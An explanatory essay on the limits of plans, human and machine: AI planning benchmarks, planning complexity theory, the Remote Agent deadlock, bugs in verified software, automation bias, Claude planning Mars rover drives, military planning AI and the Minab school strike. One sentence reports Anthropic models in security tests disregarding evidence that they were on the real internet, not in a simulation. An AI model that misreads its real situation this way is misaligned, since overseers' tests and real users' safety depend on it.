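In the shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to act on its own advice. It wrote in its notebook in year 10 that it should invest its spare cash, and in year 19 that it should buy young players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notes until current facts were hard to find among old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote its notes so completely that no plan lasted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building facilities in year 19, too late for most of them to pay off. Models with better scores tended to cut such spending near the end and renew contracts early,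 but these patterns are uncertain because there were only 15 models.

Live rivals made the game much harder. Every score in the table fell, and the board permanently fired Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten models won the title at least once. Kimi K2.6 dropped from second place to ninth, so success against predictable opponents did not reliably carry over to opponents that adapt. But the shared league ran only once, so some of the changes in rank may be luck.

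### Getting better with practice

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with experience at Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays one part of the game ten times, takes notes, and is scored on the better of its last two attempts. That part has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

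In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). They rarely experimented with different decks, although the choice of deck could double the best possible score. They also rushed towards objectives without dealing with the dangers around them. A guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

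That finding held for about three months. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so the strategy was fair, but Epoch AI removed the card because it let players skip most of the game. Even without it, frontier models now score above the median person on average.

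Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three more recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten games, by almost as much as people do. The human figures come from 13 people who could spend up to 60 hours on the game. Epoch AI measured their progress from their first two games to their last two, but compared each model's ten-game runs with separate two-game runs. The people knew that their first games didn't count and may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned.

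A planner with this ability could correct some of the mistakes that models made in *FM-Bench*, such as bidding too low hundreds of times. But the board game restarts from the same position and ends within hours. A shop owner would need to learn from a single three-year run while the street around her changed.

### From working hours to years

A 27-hour horizon covers most of the separate jobs in running a shop, such as comparing suppliers, building a stock system or working out why Tuesdays lose money. Few of them would take a skilled person more than three or four working days. If an agent has a good chance of completing each job and the grocer can check the results, it could do much of the work in a three-year plan.

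METR's time horizon doesn't measure whether the shop owner's tasks were worth doing. Choosing to sell lunches might take an afternoon, so it would count as a short task by METR's standard, but she might not know for a year whether it was a good choice. An agent could complete every 27-hour task in her plan and still run the wrong kind of shop for three years.

Extending METR's trend wouldn't solve this problem. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, and if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach that length in a little over two years. METR would then need tasks that take one person three years, and someone would have to do them or guess how long they take. Passing would show that an agent could finish an enormous, well-defined piece of work. Keeping a shop profitable for three years is different because much of that time is spent waiting for the effects of earlier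 choices.

Short trials don't reliably predict long-run performance either. In one of the *FM-Bench* worlds, the models' rankings after five years correlated only weakly (0.19) with their final rankings. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th of 15, while Fable 5, the eventual winner, was fifth after five years. If the grocer hired the AI manager that did best in a trial of a few months, she could easily choose the wrong one.

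## Can any plan be infallible?

A plan can be certain to succeed, but only in the world its planner has described. In noughts and crosses the description is exact and complete, so the certainty applies to the real game too. In a shop, something the planner left out can still ruin the plan, as the missing stove did when Mona ordered 120 eggs.

### Guarantees inside a model

Guaranteeing that a plan will succeed is more complicated when an action can have more than one outcome. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso, 2003) defines three kinds of plan for this case. A *weak plan* has a chance of reaching its goal. A *strong plan* reaches its goal under every outcome the world model allows. A *strong cyclic plan* may repeat some steps many times, but it can always still reach the goal, and it ends only when it does.

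Suppose a robot has to leave a room through a door that sometimes sticks. "Push once and walk through" is a weak plan. "Push once, and if the door sticks, use the fire exit" is a strong plan, provided the fire exit always opens, as it does in the model. "Keep pushing until the door opens" is a strong cyclic plan.

The last two plans require the robot to see whether the door has opened. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) studies plans that work without any observation. A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every starting state and with every action outcome that the model allows. For example, a robot with a broken camera may be anywhere in a ten-metre corridor. If it drives ten metres to the left, it will end up at the left-hand wall wherever it started. Few plans for a shop could work like this, because a grocer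 who fixed three years of milk orders without ever checking the stock would need very predictable demand.

A program can search for a strong plan by working backwards:

1. It lists the states in which the goal is met.
2. It adds every state from which some action is certain to lead to a state on the list, whatever its outcome, and records that action.
3. It repeats the second step until the list includes the starting state or there is nothing left to add.

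If the list includes the starting state, the recorded actions form a strong plan. If the program runs out of states to add before that, no strong plan exists. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, a 2011 paper on a planner of this type, notes that the method finds a strong plan whenever there is one. So for a small enough problem, a program can find an infallible plan or prove that there isn't one.

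Often no infallible plan exists. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot that keeps dropping things. No fixed number of attempts is certain to work, so the best available plan is to keep picking the object up until it stays in the robot's hand.

### Almost certain

If each push has a 90% chance of opening the sticking door, the chance that it is still shut after n pushes is 0.1^n. That is 10% after one push, 0.1% after three and one in a million after six. A robot that could keep pushing forever would succeed with probability 1, but no finite number of pushes makes success certain. A strong cyclic plan therefore can't guarantee success by a deadline.

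The calculation also assumes that every push has the same chance of working, regardless of what happened before. If one door in 100 is locked and the robot's model doesn't include locks, the chance of failure after three pushes is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure in the model. A thousand more pushes would only lower that chance to 1%. After three failures, there is a 91% chance that the door is locked, but the robot will keep pushing because the plan is still sound according to its model.

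### How hard are guaranteed plans to find?

Even when a model is exact, finding a plan may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete* in classical planning, where nothing is uncertain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in that class. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

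Simple actions don't necessarily make the problem easier. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions.

Planning can be difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. Sixty disks take more than a billion billion moves, and a machine that made a billion moves a second would need about 36 years to finish. The method is well known, so the only difficulty is the length of the plan.

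Bylander's theorem is about the hardest problems of this kind, and many useful problems are much easier. Bylander also identified restricted types of planning problem that a program can solve in polynomial time. Blocksworld is easy in this sense if any valid plan will do, though finding the shortest plan is much harder. Even for the hardest problems, a program with enough time and memory can always correctly determine whether a classical plan exists. The theorem therefore limits how quickly people and machines alike can find guaranteed plans.

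Adding uncertainty can make a problem impossible to solve in general. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) considered a planner that has only probabilistic information about the current state and no fixed limit on the length of its plan. They proved that it is *undecidable* whether some plan has a better than, say, 90% chance of success. No program, however long it runs, can answer this question correctly for every such problem.

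A program can search for a good enough plan by calculating the chance of success for every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. If such a plan exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends, because the program can never rule out that a longer plan would work. The theorem shows that no method can avoid this for every problem.

Both of the theorem's conditions are necessary. If the plan can have at most 1,000 steps, there are finitely many plans, and a program could in principle check them all. A grocer with a three-year lease has a limit like this. A program can also solve many individual problems that have no such limit, and it can calculate the chance of success for a given finite plan.

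Deciding whether any plan is certain to succeed is easier than deciding whether any plan succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves that for ordinary, non-quantum problems of this type, a program can always decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The answer depends only on which outcomes are possible. The answer to the 90% question also depends on how likely each outcome is, and those probabilities can combine in endlessly many ways over a long plan.

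The two theorems show that some planning problems take too long to solve and that no program can solve every problem of certain kinds, but neither shows that infallible plans are impossible.

### A deadlock in space

In May 1999, NASA put a program called the Remote Agent in charge of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The program had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe what happened in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

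Two years earlier, NASA researchers had examined part of the executive with a *model checker*, a program that works through every possible behaviour of a simplified version of other software. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, then about a week checking it. They found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would not have found them. But the researchers had not proved that the model preserved every error in the original code, so they might have missed some.

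The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on a Monday morning and completed 70% of its objectives. By seven the next morning, the executive had stopped carrying out commands. Two of its processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which programmers call a *deadlock*.

One of these processes would check for new signals and, if there were none, go to sleep until the next one arrived. This time a signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so the process missed it. The other process couldn't send another signal until it got a reply. Something similar would happen if the grocer checked her phone, saw no messages and switched it off just as her supplier texted to ask whether he should send the milk.

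The model checker had found the same kind of error in 1997, in a different part of the executive. Nobody had checked the part that failed in flight, because programmers wrote it after that check ended. The researchers were also still trying out the method and had neither the job nor the resources to check the whole program. The deadlock therefore shows that checking one part of a system guarantees nothing about the rest, not that the model checker made a mistake.

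More than 300 hours of ground testing had also missed the fault. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the fault had a 1% chance of appearing in any hour, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 hours of testing would miss it, and an 18% chance that it would appear in the first 20 hours of flight. This calculation assumes that conditions in flight were the same as in the tests, but Havelund and colleagues say that the testers had not anticipated the conditions that caused the deadlock.

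After the flight, a NASA team tried to find the error without knowing where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others built a model of those lines and ran a model checker, which found the deadlock within a weekend. They had decided where to look partly by remembering the 1997 error.

The fault never put the spacecraft in much danger, because NASA could turn off the Remote Agent with a single command. A six-hour run later that week completed the remaining objectives. The engineers wrote a correction for the faulty code, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it needed more testing and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

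### Bugs in software with proofs

Some programmers go further and write a mathematical proof that their software does what they intended, then have a computer check every step. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs despite the proofs.

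| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to networks and disks | 11 | After one lost message, some users could never see an update |
| Tools for checking the proofs | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Statements of what the software should do | 2 | The requirements didn't ensure that each request took effect exactly once |

The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have been very effective.

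The bugs came from false assumptions outside the proofs. Chapar's designers, for example, assumed a reliable network, but the program sent updates by a method that could lose or duplicate messages, and a duplicate could make an old value overwrite a newer one. The code at these boundaries was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the systems relied on.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, so the 16 bugs they found don't show how often verified commercial software fails. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), a survey of verified programs in real use, reports that engineers disagree considerably about how practical formal verification is.

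The bugs in the requirements matter for planning because a planner can prove that its plan will reach the goal as written and still disappoint the person who wrote it. If the grocer asks only for a profit in the third year, a valid plan might be to sell the freezers in December of that year.

A planner may also have evidence that its model of the world is wrong and fail to use it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several of its AI models, told during security tests that they were in a simulation, tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

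A proof can't correct a mistake like this, because it starts from the statements in the model and works out what follows from them.

### Machines that predict themselves

The computer pioneer Alan Turing gave a different reason to doubt that machines can be infallible. He said in a 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

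Turing was answering an argument that machines could never be intelligent. Logicians had proved that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer. A human mathematician, the argument went, would look for new methods and eventually settle any formula. Turing replied that mathematicians blunder while trying new methods, so it was only fair to let machines make mistakes too. He added that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

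Turing's remark applies to a machine that has to answer every question in a very broad class. A planner only has to answer the questions its plan depends on, and it can sometimes give no answer. For example, a program could search for an hour, return a strong plan if it finds one, and otherwise report failure. It would never return a plan that is wrong according to its model, but it may leave many problems unsolved. So Turing's argument is a reason not to demand a planner that always answers and never errs, but it doesn't show that every plan must be fallible.

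Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that for every physical device that makes predictions, there is at least one yes-or-no question it can't be sure of answering correctly.

For example, suppose a computer will display either "yes" or "no" at noon to answer whether it will display "no" at noon. Either answer is wrong, because "yes" predicts that it will display "no" and "no" predicts that it won't. Wolpert turns this into a question about a later time by asking whether the world will then be in one of the states that could follow only from a particular answer on the screen.

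No machine can answer every question about the future of a world it is part of, however much computing power it has and even if that world is perfectly predictable. For some questions, displaying the correct answer would make it wrong, even if someone had given the computer that answer in advance.

But planners rarely need to answer questions like this. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant because people want answers to particular questions, and he proves that for any single question there is some device that could answer it. A second computer could correctly predict what the first will display. And whether the grocer's milk will last until Friday normally doesn't depend on what her computer predicts.

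It does matter if she acts on the prediction, for instance by ordering more milk. Wolpert notes that engineers already have methods for making predictions that account for the effects of the predictions themselves. Suppose a shop publishes a forecast of how many people will come in at lunchtime. If it forecasts nobody, 60 people come, and for every two people it adds to the forecast, one fewer comes. A forecast of 40 then keeps 20 people away, so 40 come, as forecast. A shop can find a correct forecast like this as long as its customers aren't trying to prove it wrong.

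### Opponents who know the plan

Some opponents do try to make a plan fail. Suppose the grocer has to open in one of two streets, and a rival wants to open in the same street to take her customers. If he learns her plan before he chooses, he can always defeat it.

She can protect herself by tossing a coin. If he knows that she will toss it but can't see the result, she has a 50% chance of avoiding him whatever he does, so her plan can still fail. If he can wait to see where she opens, the coin won't help.

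A plan can sometimes work even when an opponent knows it. A noughts-and-crosses player can publish a complete policy that never loses, because the opponent has no winning reply to it. A strong plan likewise reaches its goal under every outcome its model allows, whether chance or an enemy chooses the outcome.

A strong cyclic plan is more vulnerable. "Keep pushing until the door opens" will almost certainly work if the door sticks at random, but not if someone is holding it shut. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) mentions UMOP, a planner built for such cases. UMOP extends weak, strong and strong cyclic plans to *adversarial planning*, in which the environment actively influences what an action does, and combines planning with game-playing techniques.

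The argument from opponents therefore rules out infallible plans only when an opponent has an effective reply and can make it in time. If the grocer signs the only available lease before her rival hears about it, he can't take the shop from her. The Go programs that lost to weak players, by contrast, had excellent records but no guarantee. An opponent can also do something the model doesn't include, as the rival might if he bought the building and refused to renew her lease.

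### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Planners usually compare several plans and choose the one with the highest estimated value. The chosen plan's estimate is likely to be too high, even if all the estimates were unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler called this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

Suppose the grocer compares 100 sites, each of which would actually earn her $50,000 a year. Her estimates are right on average but have a standard error of $20,000, which is roughly how far they typically miss. The best-looking site will seem, by luck, to earn about $100,000, so if she opens there, she can expect to earn about $50,000 a year less than she planned.

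This table shows how the problem grows with the number of equally good plans, assuming the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the best-looking plan, in standard errors | In the grocer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $17,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 | $31,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | $65,000 |
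| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | $97,000 |

The three cheapest tram lines in the earlier example overran for the same reason. The table also shows why a machine's thorough search can mislead its user. A program that compares a million plans is more likely to find a very good one, but also more likely to find one whose value it has badly overestimated.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate can still be sensible, but it is a mistake to expect the result to match the estimate. The problem is smaller when some plans really are much better than others, because the plan that looks best is then more likely to be the best one. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some figures from a faulty simulation, but this pattern remained.

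As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods, which combine each new estimate with what the planner already knew. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a separate article, published a year after theirs, that used the same kind of method and overlapped a good deal with their work. In simple cases, the correction has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's formula, m + r(g − m), where m is the average value of the plans, g is the estimate for the chosen plan, and r is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between the plans.

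If all the grocer's sites are equally good, r is 0 and her corrected estimate is $50,000, however good the site looks. If half the variation is real, r is 0.5 and a site that seems to earn $100,000 gets a corrected estimate of $75,000. She needs records of earlier estimates and results to choose r.

The same effect can make a fallible plan look infallible. Suppose a program compares 100 plans, each with a 5% chance of failure, and simulates each plan 100 times. There is about a 45% chance that at least one plan will never fail in its simulations. If the program chooses that plan, it can correctly report no failures in 100 runs, but another 100 runs would produce about five failures on average.

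### Can planners make failure negligible?

For many purposes, a one-in-a-million chance of failure is as good as certainty. A planner may be able to reduce the risk that far by setting a modest goal, leaving a wide margin or controlling the environment, and the theorems don't rule this out.

The grocer can't be sure of opening on 1 March, but she can be much more confident of opening within a year. How much a margin helps depends on how her errors are distributed. If delays follow a normal distribution, 16% of projects overrun their expected finish by more than one standard deviation, 2.3% by more than two, and about 0.003% by more than four. Doubling the margin from two standard deviations to four therefore makes exceeding it about 700 times less likely.

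The largest overruns on computing projects follow a power law, so doubling an already large reserve reduces the risk of running out of money by less than half. Margins work best when something limits how badly the plan can go wrong.

Backups have a similar weakness. If the grocer has three fridges, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance that all three fail is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. But if a power cut stops all three at once in one week out of 1,000, that chance is about 1,000 times higher. A fourth fridge would barely reduce her risk, while a generator might reduce it a lot.

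She could also change the world to fit her model. A warehouse owner can use a barrier to keep people out of the area where robots work, so the robots don't need a plan for a child running in front of them. The owner of the sticking door can prop it open. This is often better than planning for every outcome, because it reduces the number of things that can happen. But the guarantee then depends on the barrier staying up and the door staying open, so someone has to keep checking them.

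Even a tiny risk can matter if people take it often enough. If 10,000 shops each used a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of failure every day, they should expect about 37 failures between them in ten years.

The bigger difficulty is that the model itself may be wrong. Suppose a planner proves that, according to its model, a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of leaving out something important, and that such an omission would have a 10% chance of ruining the plan. The real chance of failure is then about one in 1,000, a million times the proved figure. Improving the plan within the model would barely reduce this risk, but checking the model against the world could reduce it.

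In practice, planners often have no good way to estimate that 1%. Bridge engineers can learn from a long record of earlier bridges, including those that fell down for reasons nobody had considered, and a company that makes the same delivery every day can build up its own record. In an open-ended setting, the planner can't list everything that might happen, and for the first plan of its kind there is no record to show how much such lists usually miss. The grocer can get a good estimate of how often her fridges will break down, but not of the chance that something she has never considered will close her shop before the lease ends.

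## How far should high-stakes decisions rest on machine plans?

In an open-ended setting, no plan, whether a person's or a machine's, is certain to work outside its planner's model. The possibility of failure is therefore not enough reason to reject a machine's plan. The choice should depend on each plan's *expected loss*, which is the harm from each kind of failure multiplied by its probability, then added up.

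### Comparing expected losses

Suppose the grocer can follow either her own plans or a machine's. Her plans fail 10% of the time, and each failure costs her $1,000, or 1 unit. The machine's plans fail 4% of the time, but one in eight of those failures is irreversible, such as a long lease on a shop that nobody visits, and costs 50 units.

| Planner | Loss from ordinary failures | Loss from irreversible failures | Expected loss per plan |
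|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Machine | 3.5% × 1 = 0.035 | 0.5% × 50 = 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Machine, with review | 3.5% × 1 = 0.035 | 0.1% × 50 = 0.05 | 0.085 |

The machine fails less than half as often as she does, but its expected loss is nearly three times as high. Most of that loss comes from irreversible failures, which happen once in 200 plans. The last row adds a free review that catches four-fifths of them, which makes the machine the better choice.

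The review has to catch at least 74% of those failures, or the machine's plans are worse than hers. It also has to be cheap, because the machine's advantage after review is only 0.015 units, or $15 per plan, which wouldn't buy much of an accountant's time. But if only one plan in 20 includes a step she can't undo, she can review just those and spend up to $300 on each.

The example favors her by assuming that her own failures are always reversible. If one in 20 of them caused a loss of 50 units, her expected loss would be 0.345, and she would do better to follow the machine even without a review.

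### What changes the answer

Making failures reversible can help more than making them rarer. Halving the machine's failure rate would cut its expected loss to about 0.14, still more than the grocer's. A clause that let her leave a bad lease early would reduce the loss in an irreversible failure from 50 units to 10. That would bring the machine's expected loss down to 0.085 without any review.

A review also takes time. The grocer can spend a week checking a lease, but if a fridge fails at night, the milk will spoil before she reads the machine's plan for saving it.

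Some plans are much easier to check than to make. A delivery route with 50 stops is hard to work out, but anyone can confirm in a few minutes that it visits every stop on time. Confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder. Barak and Edelman give the example of quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but is now taught to undergraduates. A three-year strategy for a shop can't be checked as quickly as a delivery schedule.

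The calculation also requires error rates, and rare failures are hard to measure. If the machine has made 300 plans without an irreversible failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a machine with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making 300 plans without one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher with the same confidence would take about 3,000 plans without an irreversible failure, all made in conditions like those the grocer faces.

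Copies of one system can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 grocers each face a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy. If their failures are independent, about five of them will go bankrupt. If they all use the same program, a shared flaw could instead create a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 go bankrupt at once. The expected number of bankruptcies is the same, but a town can replace five grocers much more easily than all of them. Each grocer's own odds are the same in both cases, so someone else has to watch for this risk.

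### Advisers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman describe two ways for a company to use a machine's plans. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions, recommends one, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People judge the argument, decide, and then see whether market share rises.

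An AI chief executive would choose a whole long-term strategy. The strategy's steps may not bring measurable progress, and there may be no short explanation of why it should work. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to each of the opponent's possible replies. The only full explanation of the sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves. The company would benefit only if it stuck with the strategy, so it would have to trust the machine blindly.

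They think boards are unlikely to do that, since people argue even about how well human chief executives perform. They also see little evidence that strategies of this kind work in an unpredictable world. They allow that a machine might have something like superhuman intuition that it couldn't explain but that would work well over many years. A board could learn to trust such intuition only from a long record of results, as it would with a person.

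Using the machine as an adviser is safer, but only while someone can reject its advice for good reasons. If it sends the grocer 40 recommendations a day and she spends three minutes on each, she needs two hours. On a busy day she will approve most of them unread, and the machine will in effect be running the shop. She may also lack the skill to judge the recommendations. The machine could correctly explain that selling milk at a loss will bring in customers, but leave out that her cash will run out in March.

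Competition makes this worse. If the shop across the road acts on its machine's advice immediately, she loses customers with every hour she spends checking. This pressure can lead people to hand over control without ever deciding to.

### How well do people check machines?

People tend to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and alerted them to problems, usually correctly. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Students also followed the computer's wrong recommendations when reliable instruments in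 front of them contradicted it.

Experience helps people resist a machine's wrong advice, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
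|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The grocer's review had to catch 74% of the irreversible failures to be worthwhile. Reading scans is very different from checking business plans, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest a catch rate of four-fifths is optimistic for a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first. She could write down her own view before looking at the machine's, but that would lose much of the time the machine was meant to save.

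An organisation can also measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by planting some in the work they check. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### Replanning instead of certainty

A planner with no guarantee can still do well if it keeps correcting its course. The clearest demonstration is FF-Replan, a program that won the first international contest for probabilistic planning in 2004, even though it ignored probability. The contest's problems involved actions with random outcomes, and many of its rivals took the odds into account. Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan explained how it worked in *FF-Replan* (2007):

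1. It simplifies the problem by pretending that each action has a single, certain outcome, such as the most likely one.
2. It gives the simplified problem to FF, a fast classical planner, which returns a fixed sequence of actions.
3. It carries out the sequence until something happens that the plan didn't predict.
4. It makes a new plan from wherever it now is.

In most of the contest's problems, a surprise caused only a short delay. If a robot dropped a block, it could pick the block up again.

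The method fails when a surprise leaves no way to recover. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning*, designed problems to show this, including one about a car that can get a flat tyre. Suppose a short road has five stages and no spare tyres, while a long road has a spare at every stop. Each stage has a 20% chance of leaving the car with a flat at the next stop. FF-Replan plans as if there will be no flats, so it takes the short road. The car gets stuck at one of the four stops along the way 59% of the time, and replanning can't help because there is no spare. A planner that accounted for flats at the start would take the long road and always arrive.

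The grocer can therefore plan her milk orders the way FF-Replan would, by assuming an ordinary week and adjusting if it turns out differently. Before she signs a lease, she has to consider what could go wrong, because a lease is hard to undo. Telling the two kinds of decision apart is difficult because some actions only look reversible. For example, she can undo a price rise in a minute, but the regular customers who left because of it may not come back.

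### A route across Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Anthropic's AI model Claude plan two drives for Perseverance, a car-sized rover on Mars. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover as it moves. For 28 years, according to NASA, human drivers had studied the terrain and sent each rover a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A bad route can end a mission. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the example of Spirit, an earlier rover that drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

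The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then criticised the route, revised it and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers ran those commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. Claude had worked only from images and data collected from orbit, but the engineers also had photographs taken on the ground. These showed the sand ripples beside one narrow stretch more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

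This was a strong review because the engineers had time, a good simulator, long experience, and information that the planner lacked. The extra information matters because a reviewer who has only the planner's information is likely to miss the same things.

The two drives are weak evidence of how reliable Claude is at this work. A planner whose routes failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The engineers also did not publish a comparison with human routes over the same ground. They estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route, which is plausible because checking a path takes less work than drawing one.

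### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people with machines directly in a series of exercises called DASH. The teams had to produce *courses of action*, which are plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft.

In the second exercise, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the machines' plans wouldn't have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and so harder to catch. The general who described the results wanted people to keep checking the plans and making the decisions for the foreseeable future.

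The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable. It reports that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because human plans often fail too.

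Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one solution a minute, a person would need 100 hours to check 6,000. No commander needs that many, but someone has to choose which ones to read. If a program chooses by estimated value, it will tend to pick plans whose value it has overestimated.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tool in the third exercise produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

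The gap probably exaggerates the machine's advantage in ordinary work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under heavy time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also covered space, cyberspace and the sea, and included protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant had only two years of training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under stress, whereas the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted all of it for its software to read. The gap also compares the best score among several tools, 97%, with the figure for people in general, 48%.

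Some of these conditions also occur in war, where staff face unfamiliar problems in a hurry. But the simulation couldn't fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second exercise, so people had to add its effects by hand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that units can carry out. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for real operations.

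A viability score also doesn't measure how much harm each failure would do. If the 3% of plans that fail would only waste fuel, a commander should prefer the machine. But if one of them would send a missile into the wrong building, he needs to know how often that happens, which the exercises didn't measure.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military was using a machine planner in combat within months of those exercises. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and other data into one picture of a battlefield. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system also finds the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons. An officer can then choose a plan by clicking on a screen.

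The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike that day hit an elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US records still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

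Officials have told several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike. But the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. Those findings were still unreleased in late November.

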